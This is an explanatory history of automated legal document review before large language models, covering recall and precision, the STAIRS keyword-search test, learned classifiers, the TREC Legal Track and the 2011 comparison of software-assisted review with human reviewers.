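# Automated review of legal documents before large language models: what was built, tested and learned since 2000

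## What legal document review is and how its success is measured

Legal document review is the work of deciding, one document at a time, which of a party's papers, emails and files it must hand over to its opponent in a lawsuit and which it may withhold. For most of its history, lawyers did this by reading the documents. As collections grew too large to pay lawyers to read, firms turned to software. They first used keyword search, then programs trained on lawyers' own decisions, and most recently large language models, which follow written instructions.

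### Discovery, responsiveness and privilege

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must give the other the relevant material it holds. English courts call it disclosure. It exists mainly in common law countries; a party to a German lawsuit can demand only documents that it can identify individually. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey by Oard and Webber (2013), describes the American procedure. The requesting party writes requests, each describing a kind of document, and the producing party must make a reasonable search for all the documents that match.

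A document that falls within a request is responsive, even if it would not change the outcome of the case. The English test is narrower and covers, roughly, documents that a party relies on or that help or harm somebody's case. Some responsive documents are also privileged, which means the producing party may withhold them. The main examples are confidential communications between lawyer and client and material that a lawyer prepared for the litigation. Deciding whether a document is privileged takes legal judgement, so a second, more expensive reading often follows the first. A party that releases a privileged document by mistake can usually demand it back, though its opponent may already have read it.

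Missing relevant documents matters more in discovery than in a web search for a recipe, where one good page is enough. The requesting party cannot search the collection itself and depends on what its opponent finds. A single email may prove what a manager knew, and nobody can say beforehand which email it is. Courts do not demand perfection, and they weigh the effort against the amount in dispute, but they can penalise a party that leaves out responsive documents or buries them among thousands of irrelevant ones. Reading everything is the obvious way to comply, but it is slow. Oard and Webber report that reviewers in public tests between 2006 and 2008 averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour. At that speed, a million documents take at least 40,000 hours.

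Lawyers have used software to select documents, to answer questions about legal texts (such as which article of a statute settles a point), and to extract clauses from contracts (such as every provision that lets a party terminate early). Success means something different for each task. For a question, one correct passage may be enough. Clause extraction means finding a few lines in a long contract, where missing one provision can have serious consequences. Document selection divides a whole collection into responsive and non-responsive documents, and the responsive ones are usually far fewer.

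### Recall, precision and the trouble with accuracy

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 documents, 1,000 are responsive. A review selects 800 documents, of which 600 are responsive.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 600 (true positives, TP) | 200 (false positives, FP) | 800 |
| Rejected | 400 (false negatives, FN) | 98,800 (true negatives, TN) | 99,200 |
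| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Prevalence, the share of the collection that is responsive: (TP + FN) / all documents = 1,000 / 100,000 = 1%
- Recall, the share of the responsive documents that the review found: TP / (TP + FN) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%
- Precision, the share of the selected documents that are responsive: TP / (TP + FP) = 600 / 800 = 75%
- F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 67%

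Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a party that hands over all of it has 100% recall and 1% precision. The ordinary average of the two is 50.5%, but F1 is about 2%, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. F1 gives equal weight to both kinds of error, which lawyers seldom do. A false positive takes someone a few minutes to read, but a false negative may never be discovered. A review with 60% recall and 75% precision has the same F1 as one with 75% recall and 60% precision, though most requesting parties would much prefer the second.

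Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is nearly useless here because true negatives far outnumber all other outcomes. The review in the table made 99,400 correct decisions out of 100,000, an accuracy of 99.4%, but a program that rejected every document would score 99.0%. The large number of true negatives also keeps elusion, the share of rejected documents that are responsive, low. Elusion is 0.4% in this example, although the review missed 400 of the 1,000 responsive documents.

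All of these figures depend on a gold standard, a set of judgements that the evaluator treats as correct, but two lawyers often disagree about the same document. A more basic difficulty is that the 400 false negatives are among the 99,200 documents that nobody selected, so someone has to look through those documents to count them.

### Keyword search and the STAIRS test

The first widely used way to avoid reading every document was Boolean search, in which the searcher joins words with AND, OR and NOT, and the computer returns all the documents that satisfy the expression and no others. *Search and Information Retrieval Science* (Roitblat, 2007), an introduction for lawyers, gives the example "(air or water) w/5 (pollution and controls)", where "w/5" means the words must appear within five words of each other. Searchers can also cut a word to its stem, so that "pollut" finds both "polluted"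 and "pollution".

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how much such queries miss in a real case, using STAIRS, IBM's commercial search product. A later retrospective on the test, *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), disclosed that the case was a $237 million suit by the City of San Francisco against the contractors who had built the Bay Area Rapid Transit system. The defendants' lawyers were searching for material to use in their own defence rather than answering an opponent's request, but they needed high recall for much the same reason. They required at least 75% of the documents relevant to any question.

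The database covered just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 information requests, and two paralegals who knew the case and the system turned them into queries. The lawyer who wrote each request read the documents they found, marked each one as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and asked the paralegals to search again if needed. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

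Precision was then easy to calculate, since the lawyers had judged everything the searches returned. For recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. Relevant documents were too rare to estimate this from a random sample of the whole collection. A typical request had only 100 to 200 of them, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the total, so a sample of 400 would be expected to contain one or two. When the evaluators sampled the whole collection as a control, they found no relevant documents.

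The evaluators instead sampled from the places where missed documents were most likely to be. If a search had ended with the query A AND B AND C AND D, they put NOT in front of one, two or three of the terms, as in A AND B AND C AND NOT D, to find documents that nearly matched. Four terms yield 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such sets, none of which overlaps with another or with the documents the lawyers had already seen. The evaluators also widened the queries with synonyms. They gave random samples from these sets to the lawyers, who did not know that the samples differed from ordinary search results. If a search had retrieved 30 relevant documents and the evaluators estimated from the samples that the neighbouring sets held another 120, its recall was 30 / 150, or 20%. Any relevant documents elsewhere in the collection would have made recall lower, so each estimate was a maximum, apart from sampling error.

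Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% across requests. The lawyers had demanded 100% of the documents they marked as vital, but Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, reported that average recall for these was 48.2%. Even that may be too high, because it leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document. If each of those requests had one vital document that every search missed, the average would drop to 32.6%.

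According to the same article, the "full text" database held only selected portions of most documents, so some of the failures may have been due to missing text. But the examples of missed documents suggest that the main problem was differences in vocabulary. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. People who had been involved wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and one set of minutes opened with the remark that everybody knew why they were there. Documents about a device that the lawyers knew as "trap correction" referred to it as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". The evaluators spent more than 40 hours tracing the terms for this one device and stopped because they had run out of time.

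The size of the collection made the problem worse. Some single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents, far too many to read, and the natural remedy was to add another term with AND. Blair and Maron showed how this lowers recall. In their example, a searcher thinks of one useful word with probability 0.6 and a second with probability 0.5, and a relevant document contains those words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. A query joining both words then has a 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 chance of retrieving the document, or about 13%. With five terms and 0.7 for every probability, the chance is under 3%. The calculation doesn't predict actual recall, because it treats the words as independent, which words in the same document rarely are, and because the searchers combined the results of many queries. But it does show why cutting a result list down to a readable length missed so many relevant documents.

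The experienced lawyers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents because they saw only what the searches returned, and four out of five of those documents were relevant. Blair tested in 1986 whether they had simply mistaken precision for recall, and the data did not support that explanation. The lawyers sometimes asked for further searching when precision was already above 75%, and accepted other results after precision had fallen. The two lawyers and two paralegals also knew the documents, having picked them for the database over the course of a year, but this did not prevent the error. According to Blair, they remembered the gist of what they had read, but a keyword system needs the exact words. When the lawyers took over the terminal for five of the requests, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

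### The dispute over what the test proved

Blair and Maron concluded that full-text search was unlikely to work well on any large collection, and suggested that subject terms assigned by human indexers would be worth their cost. Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist and leading advocate of automatic indexing, accepted their two main figures but disputed the conclusion in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He pointed out that the STAIRS test had not included a manually indexed system or a small collection for comparison.

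Other studies had made such comparisons. Medlars, the search service of the US National Library of Medicine, relied on professional indexers and covered more than 700,000 documents. Its narrow searches had reached 19% recall at 80% precision, almost exactly the STAIRS result. Its broad searches had reached 89% recall at 20% precision, but users had to read 500 to 600 documents per question. In a NASA test with 44,000 documents, searching the words of titles and abstracts gave 78% recall at 63% precision, while searching terms chosen by human indexers gave 56% recall at 74% precision. Salton therefore considered 20% recall normal, even good, at about 80% precision. He thought people who needed higher recall could broaden their queries and read more documents.

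The Medlars comparison is less reassuring for lawyers than it looks, because every document in the STAIRS database concerned the same lawsuit. Medlars covered all of biomedicine, and Salton himself said this variety kept the results of broad searches to a manageable size by making irrelevant material easy to exclude.

Blair and Maron replied point by point in *Full-text information retrieval* (1990). In 1996 Blair concentrated on the measurement itself, arguing that any recall figure depends on how hard the evaluator has looked for what the search missed, so a careless evaluator will always report good results. This argument bears directly on Salton's comparisons. A decade earlier Blair had cited the information scientist Don Swanson, who thought the recall estimates for Medlars were biased and calculated that another classic experiment might have overlooked about 90% of the relevant documents.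 Blair also maintained that 20% recall was a best case, because the searchers knew the collection unusually well and IBM had used them to demonstrate STAIRS to prospective customers.

Salton had the stronger argument about manual indexing. Blair acknowledged that the test had not compared it with full-text search, and said only that an indexed system would probably not have done much worse. The test therefore provides no data for recommending human indexers. Its measurement of the searchers' results is better supported, though only for one lawsuit and one group of searchers. These competent searchers stopped after finding about a fifth of the relevant documents, believing they had found three quarters.

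### From keywords to learned weights

Salton's remedy was to weight words by how well they indicate a document's content. A word gets more weight if it occurs often in that document, and less if it occurs in many others. The simplest formula in Salton's article divides the number of times a word appears in the document by the number of documents that contain it. A word that appears four times in a memo and in 200 documents overall gets a weight of 4 / 200 = 0.02, while "the", which appears 40 times in the memo and in all 40,000 documents, gets 40 / 40,000 = 0.001. Each document then becomes a list of weights, one for every word in the vocabulary. This method is crude, but Salton and Buckley (1988), in *Term-Weighting Approaches in Automatic Text Retrieval*, concluded from twenty years of experiments that well-weighted single words had given better results than more elaborate representations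 of text.

Weights based on word frequency do not reflect what a particular lawyer wants. STAIRS had five formulas for ranking results by word frequency, and Blair reported that none of the rankings correlated significantly with the lawyers' ratings. Salton objected that STAIRS computed its weights only from the documents a query had retrieved rather than from the whole collection.

A trained classifier adds the missing information by taking a second set of weights from lawyers' decisions. It gives each document a score:

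score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the weighted count of the first word in the document, w₁ is the learned weight of that word, and b is a constant. Lawyers first label a seed set of documents as responsive or not. In a common method of training, the program starts with every learned weight at zero and scores the labelled documents. It then slightly raises the learned weights of words in responsive documents that scored too low, and lowers those of words in non-responsive documents that scored too high. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking, then scores the rest of the collection and sorts it from highest to lowest score.

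Suppose that training on the accident request has given "accident" a weight of +2.0, "inspection" +1.1 and "lunch" −1.5, and that b is zero. A memo about an unfortunate situation never uses the word "accident" but has a weighted count of 0.8 for "inspection", so it scores 0.88. An invitation with 0.6 for "lunch" and 0.1 for "inspection" scores −0.79. The query that required the word "accident" would have missed the memo, but the classifier ranks it well above the invitation without anyone having to think of "inspection" as a search term.

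The method has its own weaknesses. The counts ignore word order, so "the city warned the contractor" and "the contractor warned the city" are identical. A word that appears in none of the labelled documents gets no weight, so the method would still miss documents containing "Roman circle method" unless other words in them raised their scores. The choice of seed set therefore matters a good deal, and at a prevalence of 1% a random sample of 500 documents will contain only about five responsive ones. Oard and Webber found practitioners divided between looking for examples with keyword queries and sampling at random to avoid bias from the queries. Somebody must also decide how far down the ranking to go. A lower cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. Like the STAIRS lawyers, whoever sets it can see the documents above the cut-off but can't judge those below it until somebody takes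 a sample.

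## The TREC Legal Track, 2006 to 2011: a public test designed with lawyers

### A search of White House email

In 1999 the US Justice Department brought a racketeering case, United States v. Philip Morris, against several tobacco companies. The companies demanded government documents in return, and in 2002 and 2003 the National Archives had to answer a request of 1,726 paragraphs, some of which sought records going back 50 years. The agency held about 20 million White House emails that might be responsive. Jason Baron, its director of litigation, gave his own account of the search in *The TREC Legal Track* (2007).

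Keyword searches cut the collection to about 200,000 emails, or 1% of the total, and 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reading them. According to *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022), this left no time to sample the other 19.8 million, so nobody could tell how much the keywords had missed. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) puts the number of emails searched at 18 million and describes the queries as more elaborate than single keywords. On either account, reading about 1% of the collection badly strained the agency, and Baron concluded that reading 1% of a collection ten times larger would be impossible.

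Baron looked for research on which search methods worked better in lawsuits and found little beyond the STAIRS test. In late 2004 he approached Ellen Voorhees, who ran the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Since 1992 TREC had given research groups the same documents and questions, collected their results by a common deadline and scored them the same way. Baron also recruited Douglas Oard, a search researcher at the University of Maryland, and the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit group of lawyers that develops good practice in discovery. TREC accepted their proposal, and the Legal Track ran every year from 2006 to 2011.

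### The tobacco documents and the negotiated queries

The organisers needed a large set of business records that anyone could study, but companies rarely publish their internal files. They used documents from lawsuits that seven tobacco organisations had settled with the attorneys general of several US states. Under the settlement, the organisations had to put these documents on the web. The track's copy contained 6,910,192 documents, ranging from one page to several thousand pages and including letters, budgets, scientific articles and some email.

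The collection was the right size and suitably varied, but it consisted of scanned paper. The software that turned the scans into text made so many mistakes, each creating a new "word", that some teams could not build an ordinary index. Lawyers had already selected these documents in answer to real requests, so the collection was not a typical company archive. In *TREC-2006 Legal Track Overview*, Baron, Lewis and Oard thought this flaw tolerable because the documents came from seven organisations and answered hundreds of different requests.

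Sedona members wrote mock complaints against fictional companies and the requests that might follow. The first year had five complaints and 43 requests. One complaint accused a tobacco company of placing its products in films and shows that children watched. For each request, two people played opposing counsel and negotiated a Boolean query. Oard and colleagues give an example from a later year, a request for scientific studies of the health effects of indoor air quality. The defendant proposed "health effect!" within ten words of "air quality", where the exclamation mark stands for any ending. The plaintiff proposed a far broader query, (scien! OR stud! OR research) AND ("air quality" OR health). They settled on (scien! OR stud! OR research) combined with "air quality" within 15 words of "health".

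This was more careful than ordinary practice, in which the producing side usually wrote a list of keywords by itself. But it was less realistic in that the negotiators could not try a query on the documents and revise it, as the STAIRS searchers had done many times.

### Boolean queries against automatic ranking

The main question in the first three years was whether software that ranks documents could beat the negotiated queries. Six teams entered in 2006. People could not judge all seven million documents for every request, so the organisers used pooling, TREC's usual method. For each request, they combined up to 100 documents from the top of each team's main list, a few from its other lists, a sample of the Boolean results, and about 100 documents that a professional searcher of tobacco archives had found by hand. Thirty-five volunteers, including lawyers, law students and paralegals,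 judged 32,738 documents.

On average across the 39 usable requests, the Boolean queries found 57% of the documents that the volunteers marked relevant. The professional searcher found another 11%, and only the ranking systems found the remaining 32%. Baron called these "dark matter" and urged lawyers to combine several search methods. But the 32% combines the results of all the teams, and no single ranking system did clearly better than the Boolean queries. The professional searcher outscored every system, although her task was to find documents that software would miss rather than to get a high score.

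The volunteers had seen only documents that at least one search had placed near the top of its list, so the 57% was not recall. In 2007 the organisers let each team submit 25,000 documents per request instead of 5,000, merged the submissions into pools of about 300,000, and had volunteers judge a sample of 500 to 1,000 from each pool. They estimated from these samples that an average request had about 17,000 relevant documents. The Boolean queries had found 22% of them, with 29% precision. The requests were new, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but much of the drop from 57% to 22% probably came from the deeper search for missed documents, as Blair would have expected.

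Even so, the Boolean queries beat every ranking system in 2007 when the organisers compared equal numbers of documents. The order reversed in 2008. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, by Oard, Hedin and colleagues, reported results for each stage of the negotiation, averaged over 26 requests. The table compares them with those of the strongest automatic entry, from the University of Waterloo, which merged the results of several ranking formulas.

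| Search | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's opening query | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
| First agreed query | 93,190 | 24% | 33% |
| Final query | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |
| Waterloo's ranking, cut to the length of the final query | 40,402 | 32% | 33% |
| Waterloo's ranking, cut at about 100,000 | 99,999 | 21% | 56% |

The comparison with the final query slightly favours Waterloo, because the organisers had narrowed some of the agreed queries to keep their results under 100,000 documents, which lowered recall and hardly improved precision. But Waterloo's longer list also found far more than the first agreed query did, at a similar length and with only slightly lower precision. Waterloo had already entered the same method in 2007, so better software does not explain the reversal. The 2008 requests were broader, with about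 five times as many relevant documents on average, which may have suited ranking better.

Neither approach was reliable. The final query's recall ranged from 0.1% on one request to 88% on another. For documents that the volunteers marked as highly relevant, a category new that year, its recall averaged 33%. Teams using ranking systems had to choose a cut-off for every request and had trouble doing so. The entry with the best average F1, 22%, was from Waterloo, which submitted the maximum number of documents every time. Oard and colleagues called the experience humbling for researchers who had expected modern ranking to win quickly.

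### The Topic Authority

The volunteers also disagreed about which documents were relevant. In 2006 the organisers had a second person rejudge 50 documents for each request. Agreement averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. In a similar check in 2008, the second assessor accepted only 58% of the documents the first had marked relevant.

In a real lawsuit, the senior lawyer who signs the response settles this disagreement, because that lawyer's reading of the request determines which documents are responsive. In 2008 the organisers rebuilt the track's interactive task, in which people could work with the software, around this role. They appointed a lawyer, called the Topic Authority, for each request. Teams acted as outside companies hired by that lawyer. They could ask for up to ten hours of the lawyer's time, send questions or show sample documents,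 and then had to sort the whole collection into responsive and non-responsive documents.

To score the results, the organisers divided the collection by which teams had selected each document. With three teams, there are 2³ = 8 groups, from the documents that all three selected to those that all three rejected. The organisers sampled every group, drawing 2,500 to 6,500 documents in total for each request. Sampling the rejected documents was the important change, because a pool of submitted documents doesn't include any that every team missed.

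Volunteers made a first pass through the sample, using a written summary of everything the Topic Authority had told the teams. Each team then saw which of its decisions the volunteers had disagreed with and could appeal. An appeal had to show that a judgement contradicted the lawyer's earlier guidance or was plainly inconsistent with another judgement, such as one on a duplicate document. The Topic Authority ruled on every appeal and knew which team had made it. In 2008 teams appealed 966 of about 13,500 judgements, and the lawyers overturned 762 of them. This 79% rate is high enough to show that the first pass alone would have been a poor gold standard, although it is not the volunteers' overall error rate, because teams chose which judgements to challenge.

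### H5 and the cigarette marketing request

Almost all the appeals concerned one request, Topic 103, which asked for all documents mentioning in-store or other retail marketing campaigns for cigarettes. It was the only request that all four teams attempted. The organisers estimated that 786,862 documents, or 11.4% of the collection, were responsive to it.

All four teams had high precision, between 71% and 81%. Three of them had recall below 20%, much like the STAIRS searchers. The fourth reached 62% recall with 81% precision. Oard and colleagues do not name this team, but NIST's submission records show it was H5, a San Francisco company that combined software with its own lawyers, linguists and statisticians. H5 submitted 608,807 documents, the largest set of the four. It used 485 of its 600 minutes with the Topic Authority, more than any other team, while one team used five minutes.

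H5 had therefore found close to half a million responsive documents with few false positives, and shown that a review could have high recall and high precision at once. It probably did so well because it had worked to learn what the lawyer wanted. The organisers agreed, but warned that four teams were too few to establish a link between consultation and recall. Responsive documents were also unusually common in this collection, at more than one in nine, so the result may not carry over to requests with a prevalence of 1% or less. One of the track's organisers, Bruce Hedin, worked for H5, although the volunteers and the Topic Authority judged the documents.

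A later score for the same request, Topic 103, is a more serious reason for caution. In 2009 the organisers reported that the best interactive entry of the previous year had an F1 of 51%, but H5's original recall of 62% and precision of 81% give an F1 of 70%. The scores probably differ because the 2009 ones used a new set of judgements. If so, H5's F1 fell by almost twenty points because different people judged a different sample, although the documents it had selected had not changed.

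### Enron email and trained software

By 2009 most discovery concerned email, but the tobacco collection had little of it, and only as scanned printouts. The interactive task moved to messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator had released them after its investigation. A public version was already popular with researchers, but it lacked attachments, which lawyers normally judge together with the message. The track prepared a new version with 569,034 messages and their attachments.

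Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, worked on seven requests, on topics ranging from off-balance-sheet accounting to gambling on football. Of the 24 results they submitted, five had recall of at least 70%, and four of those also had precision of at least 70%. H5's combination of high recall and high precision was thus no longer unique, though most results fell short of it. Researchers later compared some of these results with human reviewers' work, which started a dispute.

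The volunteers' mistakes again caused problems. Teams appealed at least 200 judgements on each of six of the seven requests, and 967 on one of them. Delgado and colleagues found a memo in which the Topic Authorities described "flagrant errors" in the first pass and suggested that human review might be more flawed than lawyers realised.

A separate task tested trained software, which received the judgements from an earlier year as examples and had to classify the rest of the collection. In 2008 the entries that used these examples generally did no better than those that ignored them. In 2009 the organisers supplied 6,500 judgements for the cigarette marketing request, nearly half of them positive. The best trained system reached an F1 of 57%, compared with 51% for the best interactive entry. On another request, only 88 of the 1,361 judgements were positive, and every system scored below 1%.

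The second result probably reflects the measurement more than the software. Suppose every team rejects the same 6 million documents and the organisers sample 2,000 of them, so each sampled document stands for 3,000. If the assessors wrongly mark one document in 500 as responsive, they make four mistakes, which add 12,000 to the estimated number of responsive documents. This hardly matters on a request with nearly 800,000 responsive documents. But if a request has only 1,000, and a team finds 800 of them, its recall will be estimated at 800 / 13,000, or about 6%, instead of 80%. Oard and colleagues concluded that their method could not reliably measure recall when responsive documents were very rare. They are that rare in many real requests, and a lawyer who samples the discarded documents in an actual case has the same problem.

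### Why lawyers and computer scientists worked together

Lawyers and search researchers worked on the same problem in the track for six years. Delgado and colleagues tried to explain this collaboration using 102 documents and seven interviews with the track's coordinators. They thought it worked largely because a lawyer, Baron, had started the project. He went looking for computer scientists because he had a problem he couldn't solve; they didn't come to him with a product that needed a use. The two professions also had similar prestige, which made it easier for each to take correction from the other.

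They also thought the role-play mattered. As well as labelling data, the Topic Authority, a lawyer, instructed the people building the system and could tell them when they had misunderstood the job. After the 2009 round, the Topic Authorities complained that some teams had no systematic plan for defining relevance, and that others cared more about trying out a favourite technique than about finding the documents. Some teams that had seldom consulted their lawyer regretted it and blamed it for their low recall. The organisers kept making the test more like real discovery rather than simplifying it to suit the software.

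This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one successful case, described largely by the people who ran it. The article discloses that Delgado had also worked for a discovery company and played a marginal part in its 2008 and 2009 entries. Without a comparable project that failed, it is hard to know which of these conditions were necessary.

In May 2008, a federal judge gave lawyers a further reason to take part. The judge wrote in Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe that the track could be expected to identify reliable search methods, and that following its recommendations would help a party show that its search had been reasonable. The 2008 overview quotes the opinion but leaves open whether the results so far had met the judge's expectations.

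Delgado and colleagues doubt that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. The track needed several years of work from many organisations and hundreds of volunteer assessors. Researchers also had to spend time on lawyers' problems that might not interest journals in their own field. Discovery already had rules about relevance and professional duty that everyone could use to judge the software. Participants in a field without such rules would first have to agree on what a good result was.

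They also note that nobody represented the public interest, including people who might become plaintiffs or defendants. This affects the scores because the Topic Authority played the producing party's lawyer and could choose a narrow reading of a request for tactical reasons, such as holding back damaging documents that arguably fell outside it. A team that followed such a reading perfectly would have 100% recall, even if the requesting party thought it had asked for more.

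The track last ran in 2011. Delgado and colleagues give no reason for its end. Its cost and dependence on volunteers would have made it hard to continue, but there is no direct evidence that they were the cause. TREC's later Total Recall Track returned to the problem of finding every relevant document.

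## Did software review better than lawyers? The 2011 comparison and its critics

### How far reviewers disagree

Any comparison of software with lawyers needs a gold standard, and the human judgements behind it vary a good deal. Overlap, a common measure of this variation, is the number of documents that both reviewers marked responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If one reviewer marks documents 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another marks 3, 4 and 5, they share two documents out of five, so their overlap is 40%. Overlap excludes documents that both reviewers rejected, because these would inflate the figure as they do accuracy.

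Ellen Voorhees of TREC compared three sets of judgements by professional assessors on about 13,400 documents and 49 search topics. Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* that any two sets overlapped by between 42% and 49%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for search systems, because people agreed only at about that level.

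*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) compared two teams of experienced reviewers who read the same 5,000 documents. Both teams marked 580 documents responsive, Team A alone marked another 629, and Team B alone marked another 858. Of the documents that at least one team marked responsive, both marked 28.1%. The teams still agreed on 70% of all the documents, mostly because both rejected 2,933 of them. These results do not support the assumption, common among lawyers, that they would agree more on a discovery request than people do on an ordinary search topic because the request is more precise and they know how to read it.

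Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the software company Autonomy, compared seven groups of reviewers on one set of documents. All seven agreed on 43% of the set, marking 9% responsive and 34% not responsive. Of the 66% that at least one group marked responsive, all seven agreed on about 14% (9 / 66).

### One review scored against two standards

Roitblat and colleagues took their documents from Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. The US Justice Department had demanded documents to assess how the purchase would affect competition, and 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million of them. The review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, and cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document. About two years later, Teams A and B reread their sample without knowing the original decisions, and two commercial systems classified the whole collection. The study tested whether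 software would match the original review as closely as a second human review did.

Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon lawyer and one of the study's authors, ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. His rulings and the teams' shared decisions together offered a second possible gold standard, but Roitblat and colleagues scored everyone against the original review. Grossman and Cormack later used the published counts to score the two human teams against the second standard.

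| | Recall / precision against the original review | Recall / precision against the teams' shared decisions and Oot's rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 48.8% / 19.7% | 77.1% / 60.9% |
| Team B | 53.9% / 18.3% | 83.6% / 55.5% |
| System C | 45.8% / 27.1% | – |
| System D | 52.7% / 29.5% | – |

Team A's F1 was 28% by one standard and 68% by the other, although its decisions were the same. The better system's F1 was 38% by the first standard, only ten points above Team A's. The choice of standard therefore made about four times as much difference as the choice between people and software, so Grossman and Cormack considered the comparison inconclusive.

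Neither standard is very good. The original review came from a large group of tired lawyers, most of whom knew little about the business issues, and Roitblat and colleagues said they could not claim to know which documents were truly relevant. The standard with Oot's rulings overstates the teams' accuracy, because it counted both teams as correct whenever they agreed. It can't be used to evaluate the software, since one of the two systems had learned partly from Oot's rulings.

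The systems agreed with the original review on 83% to 84% of documents, compared with 76% for Team A and 72% for Team B. Raw agreement can mislead, however, because a program that rejected every document would have agreed on about 90%. Roitblat and colleagues knew this and also used measures that correct for chance agreement, on which the systems again scored higher than the teams. They concluded only that software could be a reasonable substitute for a human review, a modest claim given how little the human reviews agreed with one another.

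### The Enron comparison

Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, compared human reviewers with software-assisted teams on the same requests. They used data from the Legal Track's 2009 round, in which teams searched 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. They evaluated the track's volunteer assessors as if they were another team, and estimated from a sample of about 7,000 documents per request what recall and precision the assessors would have had if they had read everything. They measured both groups against the track's own gold standard, which included the Topic Authority's corrections on appeal.

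They chose two of the eleven teams. H5, the company that had done so well on the tobacco documents, handled one request. Its staff wrote many narrow queries, each of which found a few documents that were nearly all responsive, and read 20,000 documents in the process. Cormack's own team at Waterloo handled four requests. It first searched for and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. A spam-filtering program that the university had developed learned from these judgements how to rank the rest, and the team read roughly 50,000 more from the top of the rankings, at three seconds each. The four requests took about 118 hours in total.

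| Subject of the request | Team | Documents the team read | Team's recall / precision | Assessors' recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | 6,145 | 77.8% / 91.2% | 75.6% / 5.0% (mainly law students) |
| Deals under the accounting rule FAS 140 | Waterloo | 12,646 | 67.3% / 88.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% (mainly law students) |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 4,369 | 86.5% / 69.2% | 25.2% / 12.5% (professionals) |
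| Destruction of documents | H5 | 20,000 | 76.2% / 84.4% | 36.9% / 25.5% (professionals) |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 34,446 | 76.1% / 90.7% | 79.0% / 89.0% (professionals) |
| Average | | 15,521 | 76.7% / 84.7% | 59.3% / 31.7% |

The teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Their advantage in precision was much too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. Their recall was far higher on the requests about forecasts and document destruction, but the differences on the other three requests could have been due to chance.

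Low prevalence explains much of the assessors' poor precision. The scores for the prepay request imply that about 2,500 documents, or 0.3% of the collection, were responsive. To find three quarters of them at 5% precision, the students would have had to accept about 36,000 others by mistake, which is only about 4% of the non-responsive documents. Waterloo's readers never saw most of the non-responsive documents, so they could not misjudge them. Reading everything therefore creates more opportunities for error, as well as costing more.

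Grossman and Cormack also examined the 211 documents on the football and document destruction requests that the assessors had rejected but both the software-assisted team and the Topic Authority had accepted. They attributed 137 of these rejections (65%) to plain error. In one of these documents, an employee expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., and another demanded $80 in fantasy football dues. Another 67 depended on the Topic Authority's definitions, which covered automatic warnings about full mailboxes and a message about a stepson's football game. They thought reasonable reviewers could disagree about only the remaining seven.

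These proportions deserve some caution because Grossman and Cormack did the sorting themselves, knowing how the Topic Authority had ruled, and left out the documents on which the Topic Authority had sided with the assessors. A practitioner's blog post, e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), contrasts their emphasis on human error with Webber, Chandar and Carterette's view that relevance is inherently fuzzy.

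### Objections to the comparison

Grossman and Cormack concluded that software-assisted review "can (and does)" produce more accurate results than having people read every document. Lawyers and, in 2012, a federal judge gave the study great weight, and critics began to question how far its result applied beyond the two teams it examined.

Grossman and Cormack said they chose H5 and Waterloo as the teams most likely to beat the assessors. To correct for this, they multiplied the probability of a chance result by eleven, the number of teams, and the difference remained highly significant. The correction accounts for luck but doesn't show that the two teams were typical. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) point out that all 24 submissions together averaged 41% recall and 51% precision. That average covers seven requests, while the assessors' covers only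 five. On those five, the twelve submissions by teams other than H5 and Waterloo averaged 38% recall and 44% precision, and eleven of the twelve had lower recall than the assessors.

Keeling and colleagues also object that people did some of the work credited to the software. Someone at Waterloo had read every document the team submitted, so nobody can tell how much of the team's precision came from the ranking and how much from the reader. This does not weaken Grossman and Cormack's conclusion, which concerned people and software working together, but it means the study does not justify handing over documents that no lawyer has read.

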